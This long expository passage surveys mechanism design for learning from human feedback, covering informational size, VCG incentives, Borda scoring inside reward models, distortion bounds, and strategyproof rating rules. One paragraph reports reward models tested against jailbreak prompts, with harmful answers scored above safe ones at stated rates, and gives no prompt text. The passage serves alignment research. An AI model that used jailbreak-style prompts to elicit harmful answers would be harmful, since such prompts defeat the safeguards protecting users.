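In *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility* (2002), McLean and Postlewaite introduced a measure of this influence for economies where people trade goods. They found that the conflict between honesty and efficiency becomes arbitrarily small once everyone's influence is small enough. In *Implementation with interdependent valuations* (2015), they extended the idea to collective choices with payments.

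Suppose all the other raters report their signals honestly. Their reports and rater i's together determine the probability of each possible state. If rater i lies, these probabilities change, and the sum of the absolute changes measures the shift. Rater i's informational size is the smallest ε such that, for any true signal and any lie, the shift exceeds ε with probability at most ε. An informationally small rater can therefore still shift the probabilities a lot, but only rarely.

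A rater has zero informational size if the others' signals already contain everything the rater knows about the state. For example, if three pharmacists have read the same incident report, any two of them make the third redundant. McLean and Postlewaite show that if every rater has zero informational size, a generalised VCG mechanism is efficient and honest reporting remains each rater's best choice even after everyone's types are known.

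Their mechanism calculates each rater's VCG charge from everyone's reported evidence, including the rater's own, so a rater can lie to change the estimate behind the calculation. McLean and Postlewaite prove that the gain from a lie is at most

2M(n − 1) · (the shift in the probabilities),

where n is the number of raters and M is the most that any outcome can be worth to anyone. Honesty is therefore approximately best when the shift is small enough. The factor n − 1 means that the shift must shrink faster than the group grows for this bound to be useful.

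### Two raters and a thousand

In the quadratic example, a rater's loss is the squared distance between the model's caution, x, and the rater's favourite, θ_i + ω. Now let ω be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of n raters has a signal equal to ω plus independent noise, also with variance 1. The best estimate of ω is

(s₁ + … + s_n)/(n + 1),

because the prior counts as one more observation, with a value of 0. Each signal has a weight of 1/3 when there are two raters and 1/1,001 when there are 1,000.

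Suppose rater 1 would like one unit more caution than the others do on average. With two raters, the efficient x is half a unit below rater 1's favourite. If rater 1 overstates their signal by one unit, x rises by a third of a unit and the squared distance falls from 0.25 to 0.03, a gain of 0.22. The charge doesn't change, because in this example it depends only on reported tastes. With 1,000 raters, the same lie moves x by only 0.001 and gains rater 1 about 0.002. The effort of checking the rule or reading the instructions, or the worry about getting caught, would probably outweigh that gain.

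The calculation holds only if there is a limit on what raters can report. Without one, rater 1 could overstate the signal by 1,001 units and move the estimate by a full unit. McLean and Postlewaite avoid this problem by assuming a finite number of types. Their general bound is also too loose for the normal example, where the shift in probabilities falls only from about 0.45 to 0.025, so the gain has to be calculated directly.

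A designer who won't tolerate even a tiny incentive to lie does much worse. If honesty must be exactly best whatever the others' types, the rule can respond to rater i only through θ_i + s_i/(n + 1), which determines rater i's favourite. With 1,000 raters, this number depends almost entirely on taste, because one signal barely changes the estimate and therefore the rater's favourite, so the rule has to discard nearly all the evidence. The last row of the table assumes that tastes are independent and normally distributed with variance 1.

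| | 2 raters | 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of one signal in the estimate | 1/3 | 1/1,001 |
| Rater 1's gain from overstating the signal by one unit | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| Average loss per rater if honesty must be exactly best | 0.125 | 0.996 |

With 1,000 raters, each rater would lose 1.00 on average if the developer ignored every report, so a rule that removes all incentive to misreport is almost useless. If the developer accepts a rule under which a rater could gain 0.002 by misreporting, it can use all the evidence, provided that raters still report honestly.

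If many raters misreport their evidence, the errors add up. Suppose 600 raters want a little more caution than average and 400 want much less, and each shifts their reported evidence by one unit in the direction they prefer. The estimate rises by 200/1,001, or about 0.2. It then partly reflects the raters' preferences, even though no individual had much to gain by misreporting.

### Small rewards for agreement

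McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *Informational size and two-stage mechanisms*, use small rewards to remove the remaining temptation to misreport. Their example has three bidders and two equally likely states. Each bidder has a signal that indicates the true state with the same known accuracy, and receives a reward z for reporting the same signal as the majority.

Suppose each signal is 80% accurate. If the other two bidders report honestly, an honest bidder is in the majority 84% of the time, and a lying bidder 48%. Honesty therefore earns an extra 0.36z on average, and a large enough z outweighs any gain from lying. The more accurate the signals, the less likely a single lie is to change the estimate, and the smaller z can be.

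Like the side bets for correlated types, these rewards depend on other people's reports. But they only have to outweigh a small gain from lying, and they are never negative, so nobody risks losing money on them. They make honesty exactly optimal on average over the others' types, but still only approximately optimal for each possible combination of those types. Their size depends on how informational size compares with how much a rater's own signal changes their beliefs about the others' signals.

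Small rewards could still add up to a large total when there are many raters. McLean and Postlewaite prove that the total goes to zero as the group grows if there are finitely many states and raters' signals are independent once the state is fixed, because each rater's informational size then falls exponentially. With two states and signals that are 80% accurate, if one state has ten more reports than the other, the odds in its favor are about a million to one, and one false report can change those odds only by a factor of 16. In the normal example, each rater's gain shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so the total need not go to zero. With a thousand raters, gains of 0.002 each add up to about 2.

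The developer can also split the process into two stages. Raters first report their evidence, and the developer publishes the resulting estimate. Raters then report how much they value each outcome given that estimate, and the developer uses an ordinary VCG mechanism to choose one. For the medicines question, raters would first report evidence on how often people misread dosing advice, then how cautious they want the model to be. Raters have private values in the second stage, but the developer still needs the rewards in the first.

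Rewards for agreement work badly when raters share a mistake. If most of them have read the same misleading article, a rater who knows better may expect to be in the minority and would lose the reward by answering honestly.

### When a rater is not small

Raters in a large workforce aren't informationally small if they know different things. Suppose part of ω concerns a rare drug interaction that only one pharmacist has seen. The pharmacist's report about that part moves the estimate one for one, even if 999 other people are rating. A pharmacist who prefers one unit more caution than the others would gain about 1 by overstating the danger by one unit, instead of 0.002. The group would lose a total of 1,000 from the lie.

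In lecture slides, Zame draws the same contrast using George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. In that model, only the seller knows a car's quality, so a false report is certain to change the estimate. In McLean and Postlewaite's setting, everyone has evidence about the same quality, so one false report is unlikely to matter.

An expert can also have a large influence on the estimate because their evidence is better than other people's. If one rater's noise has a variance of 0.001 and the noise of each of the other 999 raters has a variance of 1, the expert's signal gets about half the weight. A developer gains most from consulting people with rare or precise knowledge, but these people can also distort the result most easily.

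Raters who coordinate can have a large influence as a group. A bloc of 100 among 1,000 raters has a combined weight of about 0.1, and organised groups have clearer motives to misreport than contractors do. Members of a bloc could also collect rewards for agreeing with one another.

Each rater's weight also depends on the number of raters per question. Four people judged each comparison in MultiPref, the dataset that Jha analysed, so each would have a weight of 1/5 in the normal example. With two raters the weight is 1/3, and with one it is 1/2. A reward model combines evidence from many prompts, which can reduce these weights, but only where the same facts are relevant to the other prompts.

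Bergemann and colleagues expect that every agent's signal will usually have a meaningful effect on predictions about the state. That is plausible for a few advertisers who each know their own customers, but less so for a thousand contractors judging whether an everyday explanation is clear.

### The best honest rule

When each rater has a lot of influence and a significant temptation to misreport, the developer can look for the best rule among those that make honesty optimal for raters. Economists call this a second-best mechanism. With two outcomes, the problem reduces to one dimension, as in the earlier example with sA and sB.

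Jehiel and Moldovanu describe two extensions. The same reduction works with more outcomes if each agent cares about only one distinction, such as winning or losing an auction. The designer can also drop any signal that matters only to other people and varies independently of everything its owner cares about, since no incentive-compatible mechanism could use it.

Otherwise, the problem is hard with three or more outcomes. Jehiel and Moldovanu compare it to maximising a seller's revenue when private values have several dimensions. In that problem, the equality of cross-derivatives becomes a partial differential equation that economists have solved only in special cases. The quadratic example has infinitely many outcomes but avoids this difficulty, because a rater's favourite x determines how that rater ranks all the others. Preferences over the many ways a language model might behave rarely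 have such a simple form.

### Guarantees for auctions

Computer scientists have instead looked for mechanisms that always secure some fraction of the best total value. A mechanism is an α-approximation if its expected total value is at least 1/α of the best possible total for every combination of types, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about how likely the types are. In the results below, honesty must be each participant's best choice whatever the others' types are, and participants must never lose by taking part.

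In *Private Interdependent Valuations* (2021), Eden, Goldner and Zheng study the sale of one item to n bidders. Each bidder has a private signal, which is a single number, and a private valuation function, v_i(s₁, …, s_n), which turns everyone's signals into that bidder's value for the item. Raters have a similar combination of evidence, like the signal, and taste, like the valuation function.

When valuation functions are private, a bidder can also cheat by understating their signal, which makes the item look less valuable to rivals, and then reporting a valuation function that restores their own apparent value. Under single-crossing, which here means that a bidder's signal affects their own value at least as much as anyone else's, an auction can be fully efficient if the functions are public. Eden and colleagues show that if the functions are private, no mechanism can guarantee more efficiency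 than giving the item to a random bidder would.

They therefore assume submodularity over signals, which means that a signal matters less when the other signals are already high. Formally, if every signal in s′₋ᵢ is at least as high as the corresponding one in s₋ᵢ, then for any increase δ > 0,

v(s_i + δ, s₋ᵢ) − v(s_i, s₋ᵢ) ≥ v(s_i + δ, s′₋ᵢ) − v(s_i, s′₋ᵢ).

The sum of the signals and the highest signal both satisfy this condition. The product of two signals does not, because each matters more when the other is high. Submodularity is plausible when raters have overlapping evidence of a danger, but not when two clues reveal the danger only in combination.

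Under this condition, Eden and colleagues constructed an O(log² n)-approximation, where n is the number of bidders. The guaranteed factor grows at most in proportion to log² n, so going from 1,000 bidders to a million raises it about fourfold. *Constant Approximation for Private Interdependent Valuations* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) then achieved a constant factor, which does not grow with n. This result also covers several identical items when each bidder wants one. With public functions, *Better Approximation for Interdependent SOS Valuations* (2022) improved the known factor from 4 to 3.315.

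These mechanisms build on a test of each bidder, in which the designer calculates what every rival's value would be if that bidder had the lowest possible signal. The bidder becomes a candidate if their own value is higher than all of these. Bidders can't make their rivals look weaker by understating their own signal, because the test already assumes the lowest one. In the simplest case, only one other bidder's signal can lower the highest bidder's value. There are then at most two candidates, and giving each the item with probability 1/2 achieves at least half the best possible total value. Submodularity makes a version of this possible more generally, because it limits how much the other bidders' signals can separately lower a value.

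An example adapted from Eden and colleagues shows why randomness is essential. Suppose only bidder 1 knows whether s is 0 or 1. The item is worth 1 + s to bidder 1 and 100s to bidder 2, so bidder 1 should win when s is 0 and bidder 2 when s is 1. But a higher s also makes bidder 1 want the item more, so to keep bidder 1 honest, a mechanism can't lower bidder 1's chance of winning as s rises. If bidder 1 wins with probability p when s is 0, bidder 2 wins with probability at most 1 − p when s is 1. No choice of p secures much more than half the best total in both cases. Without randomness, p must be 0 or 1, and the mechanism can lose almost the entire total.

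### One choice for everyone

An auction decides who gets an item, but when a developer trains one model, everybody gets the same one. Cohen, Feldman and colleagues (2022) study this kind of shared choice in *Interdependent Public Projects*, using the example of a town that must pick which facilities to build. Their setting is easier than model training in some respects, because each person's signal is a single number and the valuation functions are public.

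Even so, the auction guarantees do not carry over. With m projects to choose from, there are cases that satisfy submodularity in which no universally truthful mechanism, even with payments, guarantees more than 1/m of the best total. A random choice would achieve the same. A mechanism is universally truthful if honesty is best even for someone who knows how its random draws will turn out. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds if honesty need only be best on average over those draws. For training rules without payments that make honesty every rater's best choice, a separate worst-case bound is 1/k with k raters.

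The designer can achieve a quarter of the best total if it is possible to exclude people from the chosen project, such as a library or swimming pool, and if each person's value is the sum of a part that depends on their own signal and a part that depends on the others' signals. The mechanism excludes some people at random. Like the geologist who reports for a flat fee, they then have no stake in the choice and no reason to lie about their signals.

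A developer could copy this for a specialised model by consulting people who will not have access to it. But those raters still have a stake if they care how the model treats other people, and a developer that wants everyone to use its model can't exclude anyone.

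## What comparisons lose even when raters are honest

So far, the developer has lost value because raters have reasons to misreport. It can also lose information when raters are honest, because a comparison conveys so little. These problems need different remedies, though people often confuse them. Richer questions can recover some of the lost information, but they can't get around the impossibility theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to pharmacists who rate answers for a flat fee and will never use the model, but a developer who asks them only which of two answers is better will still miss most of what they know.

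### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, which comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule. The Borda score of an answer y is the probability that a random rater prefers it to an answer z drawn at random from those the developer compares:

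Borda(y) = E_z[P(y preferred to z)].

If z happens to be y itself, it counts as half a win.

The proof starts from the loss that the developer minimises when fitting the model. Raising the score r(y) slightly changes this loss at a rate proportional to the gap between the win rate the model predicts for y and the win rate y actually has. At the minimum the gap must be zero for every answer, which gives the first-order condition

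E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = Borda(y).

The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

For example, the three possible responses to the medicines question are: A (full answer), B (decline) and C (short answer with a warning). Suppose 55 raters rank them A, C, B and 45 rank them C, B, A, and the developer compares every pair equally often.

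| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full answer | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B: decline | 45% | – | 0% | 22.5% |
| C: short answer with warning | 45% | 100% | – | 72.5% |

A majority of raters rank A first, so A beats each of the other answers head to head, but C has the highest Borda score. (Leaving out each answer's comparison with itself doesn't change the order.) Solving the first-order conditions gives C a reward 0.53 higher than A's. The reward model therefore predicts that 63% of raters prefer C to A, but 55% actually prefer A. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives A and C equally often, the trained model would give C about 200 times as often as A.

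Whether C is the wrong choice depends on how much the raters care. Suppose everyone values their favourite at 1 and their least favourite at 0. If the 55 raters value C at 0.9, C is worth 94.5 in total and A is worth 55, so C is efficient. If they value C at 0.1, its total falls to 50.5 and A is efficient, but the comparisons are identical in both cases.

The winner can also depend on which answers the developer compares. Suppose the pool contains nine differently worded versions of A, the full answer, instead of one, and raters are indifferent among them. C is now compared with a version of A most of the time and usually loses, so every version of A now ranks above C, even though no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates.

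The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, which can make its ranking worse. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a model whose scores are linear in fixed features can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It includes who the rater is, which criterion they applied and whether they made a mistake.

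They give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 of 100 students each lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant and the other 20 each gain 50. Mentioning it adds 920 units in total but loses the vote by 80 to 20. If the developer trains on these votes, the chatbot will mention the grant less often.

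More data would not fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank answers by their average value, even with unlimited samples. The ranking is correct if raters' departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each answer. The grant violates this condition because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about ordinary advice.

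They also tested a case in which the hidden context was the criterion for judging answers. In a dataset from Anthropic, raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models trained on this data against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on the helpfulness data and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

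Their remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer and judge the answer by the low end of that range. In one version, this cut the 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method can detect that raters disagree for some unrecorded reason, but it can't identify the reason.

### How much strength of preference comes through

Raters who waver reveal something about how strongly they feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each rater i has a value u_i between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses between two answers with probability

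P(i prefers y to y′) = σ(γ · (u_i(y) − u_i(y′))).

The number γ (β in Gölz and colleagues' notation) measures how reliably choices follow values and is the same for everyone. If the developer could ask one rater about the same pair many times and get an independent choice each time, it could calculate that rater's gap in value from the frequencies. With one comparison from each of many raters, it sees only an average over different people, and because σ is curved, that average gives a distorted measure of the average gap in value.

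For example, suppose γ is 10 and there are 100 raters. Nine value an unusual answer at 1 and an ordinary answer at 0. The other 91 value the ordinary answer at 0.02 and the unusual one at 0. The 9 almost always pick the unusual answer, while the 91 pick the ordinary one only 55% of the time. The unusual answer therefore gets about 9 + 41 = 50 votes, even though its total value is 9 and the ordinary answer's is 1.8. The minority's gap in value is fifty times the majority's, but it moves the probability of a choice only ten times as far from one half. If there are many ordinary answers like this one, every pair splits evenly, and the developer can only guess which answer is the most valuable.

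Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, which is the highest average value the developer could have achieved divided by the average value it does achieve, in the worst case. From examples like this one they prove that, with one comparison per rater and enough possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(γ/2) · (1 + e^(−γ))/(1 − e^(−γ)).

The bound is about 1.1 when γ is 1 and 5 when γ is 10. Nash learning from human feedback achieves it. This method looks for a model whose answers raters prefer, on average, at least half the time over those of any rival model within the same distance of the starting model.

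A standard reward model does worse, but by less than researchers first thought. Without a drift penalty, the trained model always gives the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues could show only that the distortion grows no faster than γ², which allows a factor of 25 when γ is 10. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered the upper bound to twice the unavoidable minimum, or 10 in this case. The new bound is nearly tight for large γ.

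A limit on drift can make distortion much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with γ. In these cases, nearly all the comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but is less accurate about the two answers that the trained model must choose between. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that the exponential growth is caused by this mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the starting model gives. If raters compare answers drawn from the starting model and the developer caps extreme rewards, distortion again grows only in proportion to γ.

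The guarantees get worse as γ increases, which means they get worse as raters become more consistent. A rater who always picks their favourite reveals nothing about how strongly they prefer it. When all raters are like this, even the best voting rules have a distortion that grows with the number of possible answers, which is enormous for a language model. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) studies guarantees that depend instead on the number of features that determine people's values.

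These are worst cases, and ordinary losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the best possible guarantee to every group in a set of overlapping groups at once, using a model that can answer different groups differently. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group could have had 28% more value on average from the best single policy for that group, compared with 8% under their method.

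These bounds measure a loss that arises only because the developer asked raters for comparisons instead of their full values. This is not the loss in Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem, because values are private in this framework, so VCG payments could make it best for raters to report them in full.

### Asking for more

With one comparison per rater, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between two passionate groups. A second comparison on a similar pair can help distinguish them, because indifferent raters will repeat their first choice about half the time, while passionate raters will nearly always repeat it. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. In some models, having raters choose the best of three answers can also recover it. The time a rater takes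 to decide also provides information about how strong their preference is.

Developers can also ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer to another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), models trained on feedback that included this information got better ratings and scored higher on preference benchmarks. The paper suggests asking raters how much of a fixed budget they would pay for the better answer.

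More detailed reports give raters more to exaggerate. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study rules that make honesty each rater's best strategy without payments. One such rule reduces each person's report to a vote for one side or the other on every question the model will face. Because the rule ignores how much people care, nobody can gain by overstating it, but the developer also loses the information that more detailed questions would supply.

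### Wanting something and knowing something

Even if raters report how strongly they prefer an answer, their reports still do not separate what they want from what they know. The two types from the earlier example, one who likes caution and one who knows of a danger, rank every pair of answers alike. They would also give every answer the same numerical rating and, in the Bradley–Terry model, choose between any two answers with the same probabilities. The reason a rater prefers an answer is therefore hidden context that cannot be uncovered by asking how good the answers are, however many such questions are asked.

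The loss can be large even if every rater is honest. Suppose 10 of 100 raters pick an answer with a warning and the other 90 pick the full answer. If the 10 just like warnings, the full answer may be best for the group. But if they have all read a safety notice that the others missed, the other 90 might change their minds after reading it, and the warning would then be best for all 100. The vote is 90 to 10 in both cases, so any rule that uses only the votes must give the same result in both.

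Asking raters separately what they want and what they believe would solve this for honest raters who can tell the two apart. The developer could pool the beliefs, then weigh the wishes, as in McLean and Postlewaite's two-stage mechanism. It would still have to work out which raters had read the same notice, to avoid counting one piece of evidence ten times.

Work from 2025 and 2026 comes close to such a form but does not quite adopt it. Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of judgment, and notes that agreement among raters is a reasonable check on factual judgments but a poor one on preferences, because people who want different things have no reason to agree. Under the forecasting contracts discussed earlier, experts report only their beliefs.

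*RLHS* (2025) takes the opposite approach and removes the evaluator's beliefs from the rating. An evaluator normally judges an answer partly by predicting what will happen to a user who follows it. In *RLHS*, a model simulates what happens, and the evaluator rates the answer after seeing the result. This removes mistaken predictions from the training data, but it also removes the pharmacist's correct ones, so the simulation must already include what the pharmacist knows.

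Raters may also struggle to separate the two questions. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are and favour answers that agree with them. An honest reply to "Is this true?" can therefore partly reflect what the rater likes.

If a form asks raters to report their tastes and evidence separately, raters with a stake in the outcome are again tempted to report a taste as evidence. Comparisons alone don't create that temptation, because the developer has to treat tastes and evidence alike.

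## Voting rules and payment schemes proposed for human feedback

A form that asks separately about tastes and evidence gives raters a reason to misreport if they have a stake in the outcome. Most developers pay raters the same wage regardless of how their labels affect the model, so any incentive to be honest has to come from the voting rule. A theorem from the 1970s limits how well voting rules can provide that incentive, even when no rater has information that would change another's preferences.

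### Why votes invite misreporting

In the earlier example, 55 raters ranked the answers about medicines in the order A, C, B, and 45 ranked them C, B, A. C had the highest Borda score, so a standard reward model would favour it. If 36 of the 55 ranked C last instead, A would overtake C, and all 55 prefer A to C.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests rules that are harder to manipulate, such as those that pick any answer that beats every other by a majority. Some developers use such a rule unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues note that many replace the split among raters with a single majority label before fitting the reward model, which then ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win (the Copeland rule). A wins both of its contests here, so the 55 have no reason to lie.

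In other cases, raters can still gain by misreporting their rankings. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so no answer beats both others and the rule needs another way to choose. If it picks A, the second rater gets their last choice. By reporting C, B, A instead, that rater makes C beat both other answers and gets their second choice. Whichever answer the rule picks, one of the three raters can gain in this way.

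A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that when voters may rank the outcomes in any order, a deterministic strategyproof rule either always follows one fixed voter or has at most two outcomes that can win.

### What strategyproof training costs

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues applied this theorem to model training in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In their setting, k raters each label n pairs of answers. Each answer has a list φ of d known features, such as its length or number of warnings. Rater i's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, ⟨θ_i, φ⟩, and the rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. A dishonest rater labels as though they had different weights. The developer wants the model with the highest average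 reward across the raters.

Existing methods that maximise this average are easy to manipulate. Suppose rater 1 cares only about detail and rater 2 only about caution. Answer a scores 1/2 on both features, while answer b scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on caution. If both raters report honestly, answer a totals 1 and answer b totals 3/4, so the developer picks answer a. If rater 1 claims to dislike caution as much as they like detail, the reported total for answer a falls to 1/2 and answer b wins. Rater 1's reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

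One dishonest rater can do far more damage by claiming to value a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose answer a is worth nearly 1 in total to the other raters and nothing to rater 1. Answer b is worth 0.01 to rater 1 and nothing to the rest, but it also has a feature no rater values, such as a particular layout. Rater 1 can make b look better than a by claiming to care intensely about that layout, and the group then gets a total value of 0.01 instead of nearly 1.

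Making the rule strategyproof would prevent this, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the outcome can be nearly as bad. Their proof turns any strategyproof training method into a voting rule. It considers one prompt with several possible answers and gives each answer its own feature, so that a rater's weights can express any ranking. Each rater values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1, and the others at almost 0. From these values, the training method produces an answer for every set of rankings, and since the method is strategyproof, so is the resulting voting rule.

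The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that this rule must follow a dictator or choose from at most two answers. Suppose rater 1 is the dictator and ranks a₁ first and a₂ second, while everyone else ranks a₂ first and a₁ last. The rule picks a₁, which is worth 1 in total, although a₂ is worth almost k. If the rule can pick only two answers, suppose everyone ranks those two at the bottom and the same other answer first. The rule then picks an answer worth almost nothing, although another is worth 1 to everyone.

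In the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. Measured as a difference in average reward, the loss is at least (k − 1)/k. With 1,000 raters, the guarantee can be no better than 0.1% of the optimum. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the bound to random rules using Gibbard's later theorem that a strategyproof random rule must be a lottery over dictators and rules limited to two outcomes. If every rater has a different favourite but all share a second choice, a randomly drawn dictator will pick an answer that pleases only one person instead of the shared second choice, which would please everyone.

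This bound doesn't derive from Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem. Values are private in this setting, because each rater's reward depends only on that rater's own weights, and the bound would be the same if every fact about the world were public. VCG payments would remove the bound, whereas no payments would remove the limit in Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem. A developer that pays flat wages to raters with a stake in the outcome therefore faces the voting bound first, and would face the theorem's limit only after introducing payments that depend on what raters report.

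### Taking the median

The worst cases in that proof arise only if raters can hold any ranking. Economists have long known that better rules exist when the possible preferences are more limited. For example, suppose raters disagree only about how cautious a model should be, and each likes a level less the further it is from their favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The developer can ask each rater for their favourite level and choose the median. A rater whose favourite is above the median can't raise it by naming a higher level, and could only lower it by naming one below the median.

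Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to many features with an algorithm they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs. It estimates each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons alone, with a region of plausible values around each estimate. For each feature, it takes the median of the raters' weights. Since the true weights are uncertain, it scores each candidate model by the least favourable medians that the plausible values allow, then picks the model with the highest score.

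The extra assumption is that the average features a model can achieve form a box, meaning the developer can set each one anywhere in its range without affecting the others. Training then splits into a separate vote on each feature. The model gives as many warnings as possible if the median weight on warnings is positive, and as few as possible if it is negative. A rater who dislikes warnings can't change a positive median by exaggerating that dislike. The assumption is plausible for tone and spelling, but it fails for length and warnings because a very short answer can't contain a long list of warnings.

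Honesty is only approximately best under this algorithm, because errors in the estimates can tip a median from one sign to the other. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rater can gain at most about κ_i · √(d/n), where κ_i is smaller the better the rater's comparisons cover the range of possible models. The loss in average reward is at most about

√(d/k) + κ* · k · √(d/n),

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best model. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. With 10 features, 100 raters and κ* equal to 1, each rater would need to label about 10 million pairs to bring the second term down to 0.1. This is an upper bound, so the algorithm may do much better in practice, but the bound offers little reassurance for realistic amounts of data.

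The first term also depends on how opinions are distributed. The proof relies on the median weight approaching the average as the number of raters grows, which happens when opinions are spread symmetrically but not always when they aren't. In the Pell Grant example, 80 students each lost 1 from reading about the grant and 20 each gained 50. The median is −1 and the average is 9.2, and recruiting more students in the same proportions would not bring the two figures closer.

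### RLHF as a vote on separate issues

Wojtowicz and colleagues proved in August 2026 that ordinary RLHF can be strategyproof under certain conditions. They assume that values are weighted sums of features, and they treat each comparison between two answers that the model will face as a separate issue. They show that a standard reward model gives every rater the same expected benefit as a lottery in which the developer draws a random rater for each issue and lets that person choose.

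For instance, if 70 of 100 raters prefer the first answer, the lottery picks it 70% of the time. A rater who prefers the second answer but votes for the first would raise this to 71% and be worse off. When the same raters label every issue in the same proportions, the rule is a random dictatorship.

The result requires that raters always pick the answer they prefer, even when the preference is slight. In the Bradley–Terry model, an honest rater with a mild preference might pick the preferred answer only 55% of the time, and would gain by exaggerating and picking it every time. The result also requires that the training comparisons match those that arise in use, and that the model choose between answers with the probabilities its fitted scores predict. A light penalty for drift pushes these probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the proof no longer applies.

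A strategyproof rule can still choose badly, so this does not conflict with the 1/k bound. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss from any random dictatorship is unbounded when more than one person's welfare counts. The worst case arises when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite.

Random dictatorship may lose less welfare with real preferences than in the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated its results for people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and the chatbot answers in Community Alignment. In all four, it lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare. Even so, some of the 2,387 Community Alignment raters in the analysis would have been better off with a model that chose between answers at random. The calculations infer how strongly people feel from their choices,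 so they could miss the minorities that make the worst case so bad.

### Voting when raters learn from one another

These voting results all assume private values. Without payments, interdependent values make honest reporting harder still, even when each rater knows only a single number. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who must choose between a safe option and a risky one. In the medicines case, the safe option could be to decline and the risky one to answer in full. Declining is worth 0 to both raters. A full answer is worth

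θ₁ + θ₂/2 to rater 1 and θ₂ + θ₁/2 to rater 2,

where each rater knows only their own θ, which lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose θ₁ is −0.3. If θ₂ is 0.8, a full answer is worth 0.1 to rater 1 and 0.65 to rater 2, so both want it. If θ₂ is 0.4, it is worth −0.1 to rater 1 and 0.25 to rater 2, so only rater 2 wants it. If the rule chose the full answer in only one of these cases, rater 2 would always report the θ₂ for that case. The rule must therefore choose the same outcome in both.

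Similar pairs of cases connect the situations in which only one rater wants the full answer to those in which neither does, so a deterministic rule that meets the ex post requirement must make the same choice in every situation. The argument holds whenever the weight on the other person's number is strictly between 0 and 1. Even dictatorship fails this requirement, because a dictator who learned what the other rater knew would sometimes wish they had reported something else.

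Lotteries can help when there are three outcomes, but not when there are only two. Feng and colleagues add an outcome that is worth −1 to both raters, and construct a lottery that makes honesty best for each rater whatever the other knows. The bad outcome takes the place of a payment, because a rater who pushes the probability of the full answer too high also makes the bad outcome more likely. Even when both raters have θ = 1, and so want the full answer as much as possible, the lottery gives them the bad outcome 27% of the time. A language model could run such a lottery, but this is unattractive because it would sometimes have to give a deliberately poor answer.

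If honesty only has to be the best strategy on average, voting can do better. In *Voting with interdependent values*, Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2023) study an odd number of voters choosing a point on a line. Each voter's favourite point is a weighted average of their own signal and the mean of everyone else's signals. The Condorcet winner, which beats every other outcome in a majority vote, is the median voter's favourite point given all the signals.

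A direct rule that picks this winner would give voters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose three raters have signals of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and each weights their own signal by 0.6 and each of the others by 0.2. The middle rater's favourite is 0, and the third rater's is 0.2. If the third rater reports 1 instead of 0.5, the rule calculates the middle rater's favourite as 0.1, which is closer to what the third rater wants. Gershkov and colleagues prove that no mechanism without payments can always pick the Condorcet winner when signals can take any value in a range, even if honesty need only be best on average. The exceptions are when values are private or when all voters want the same outcome.

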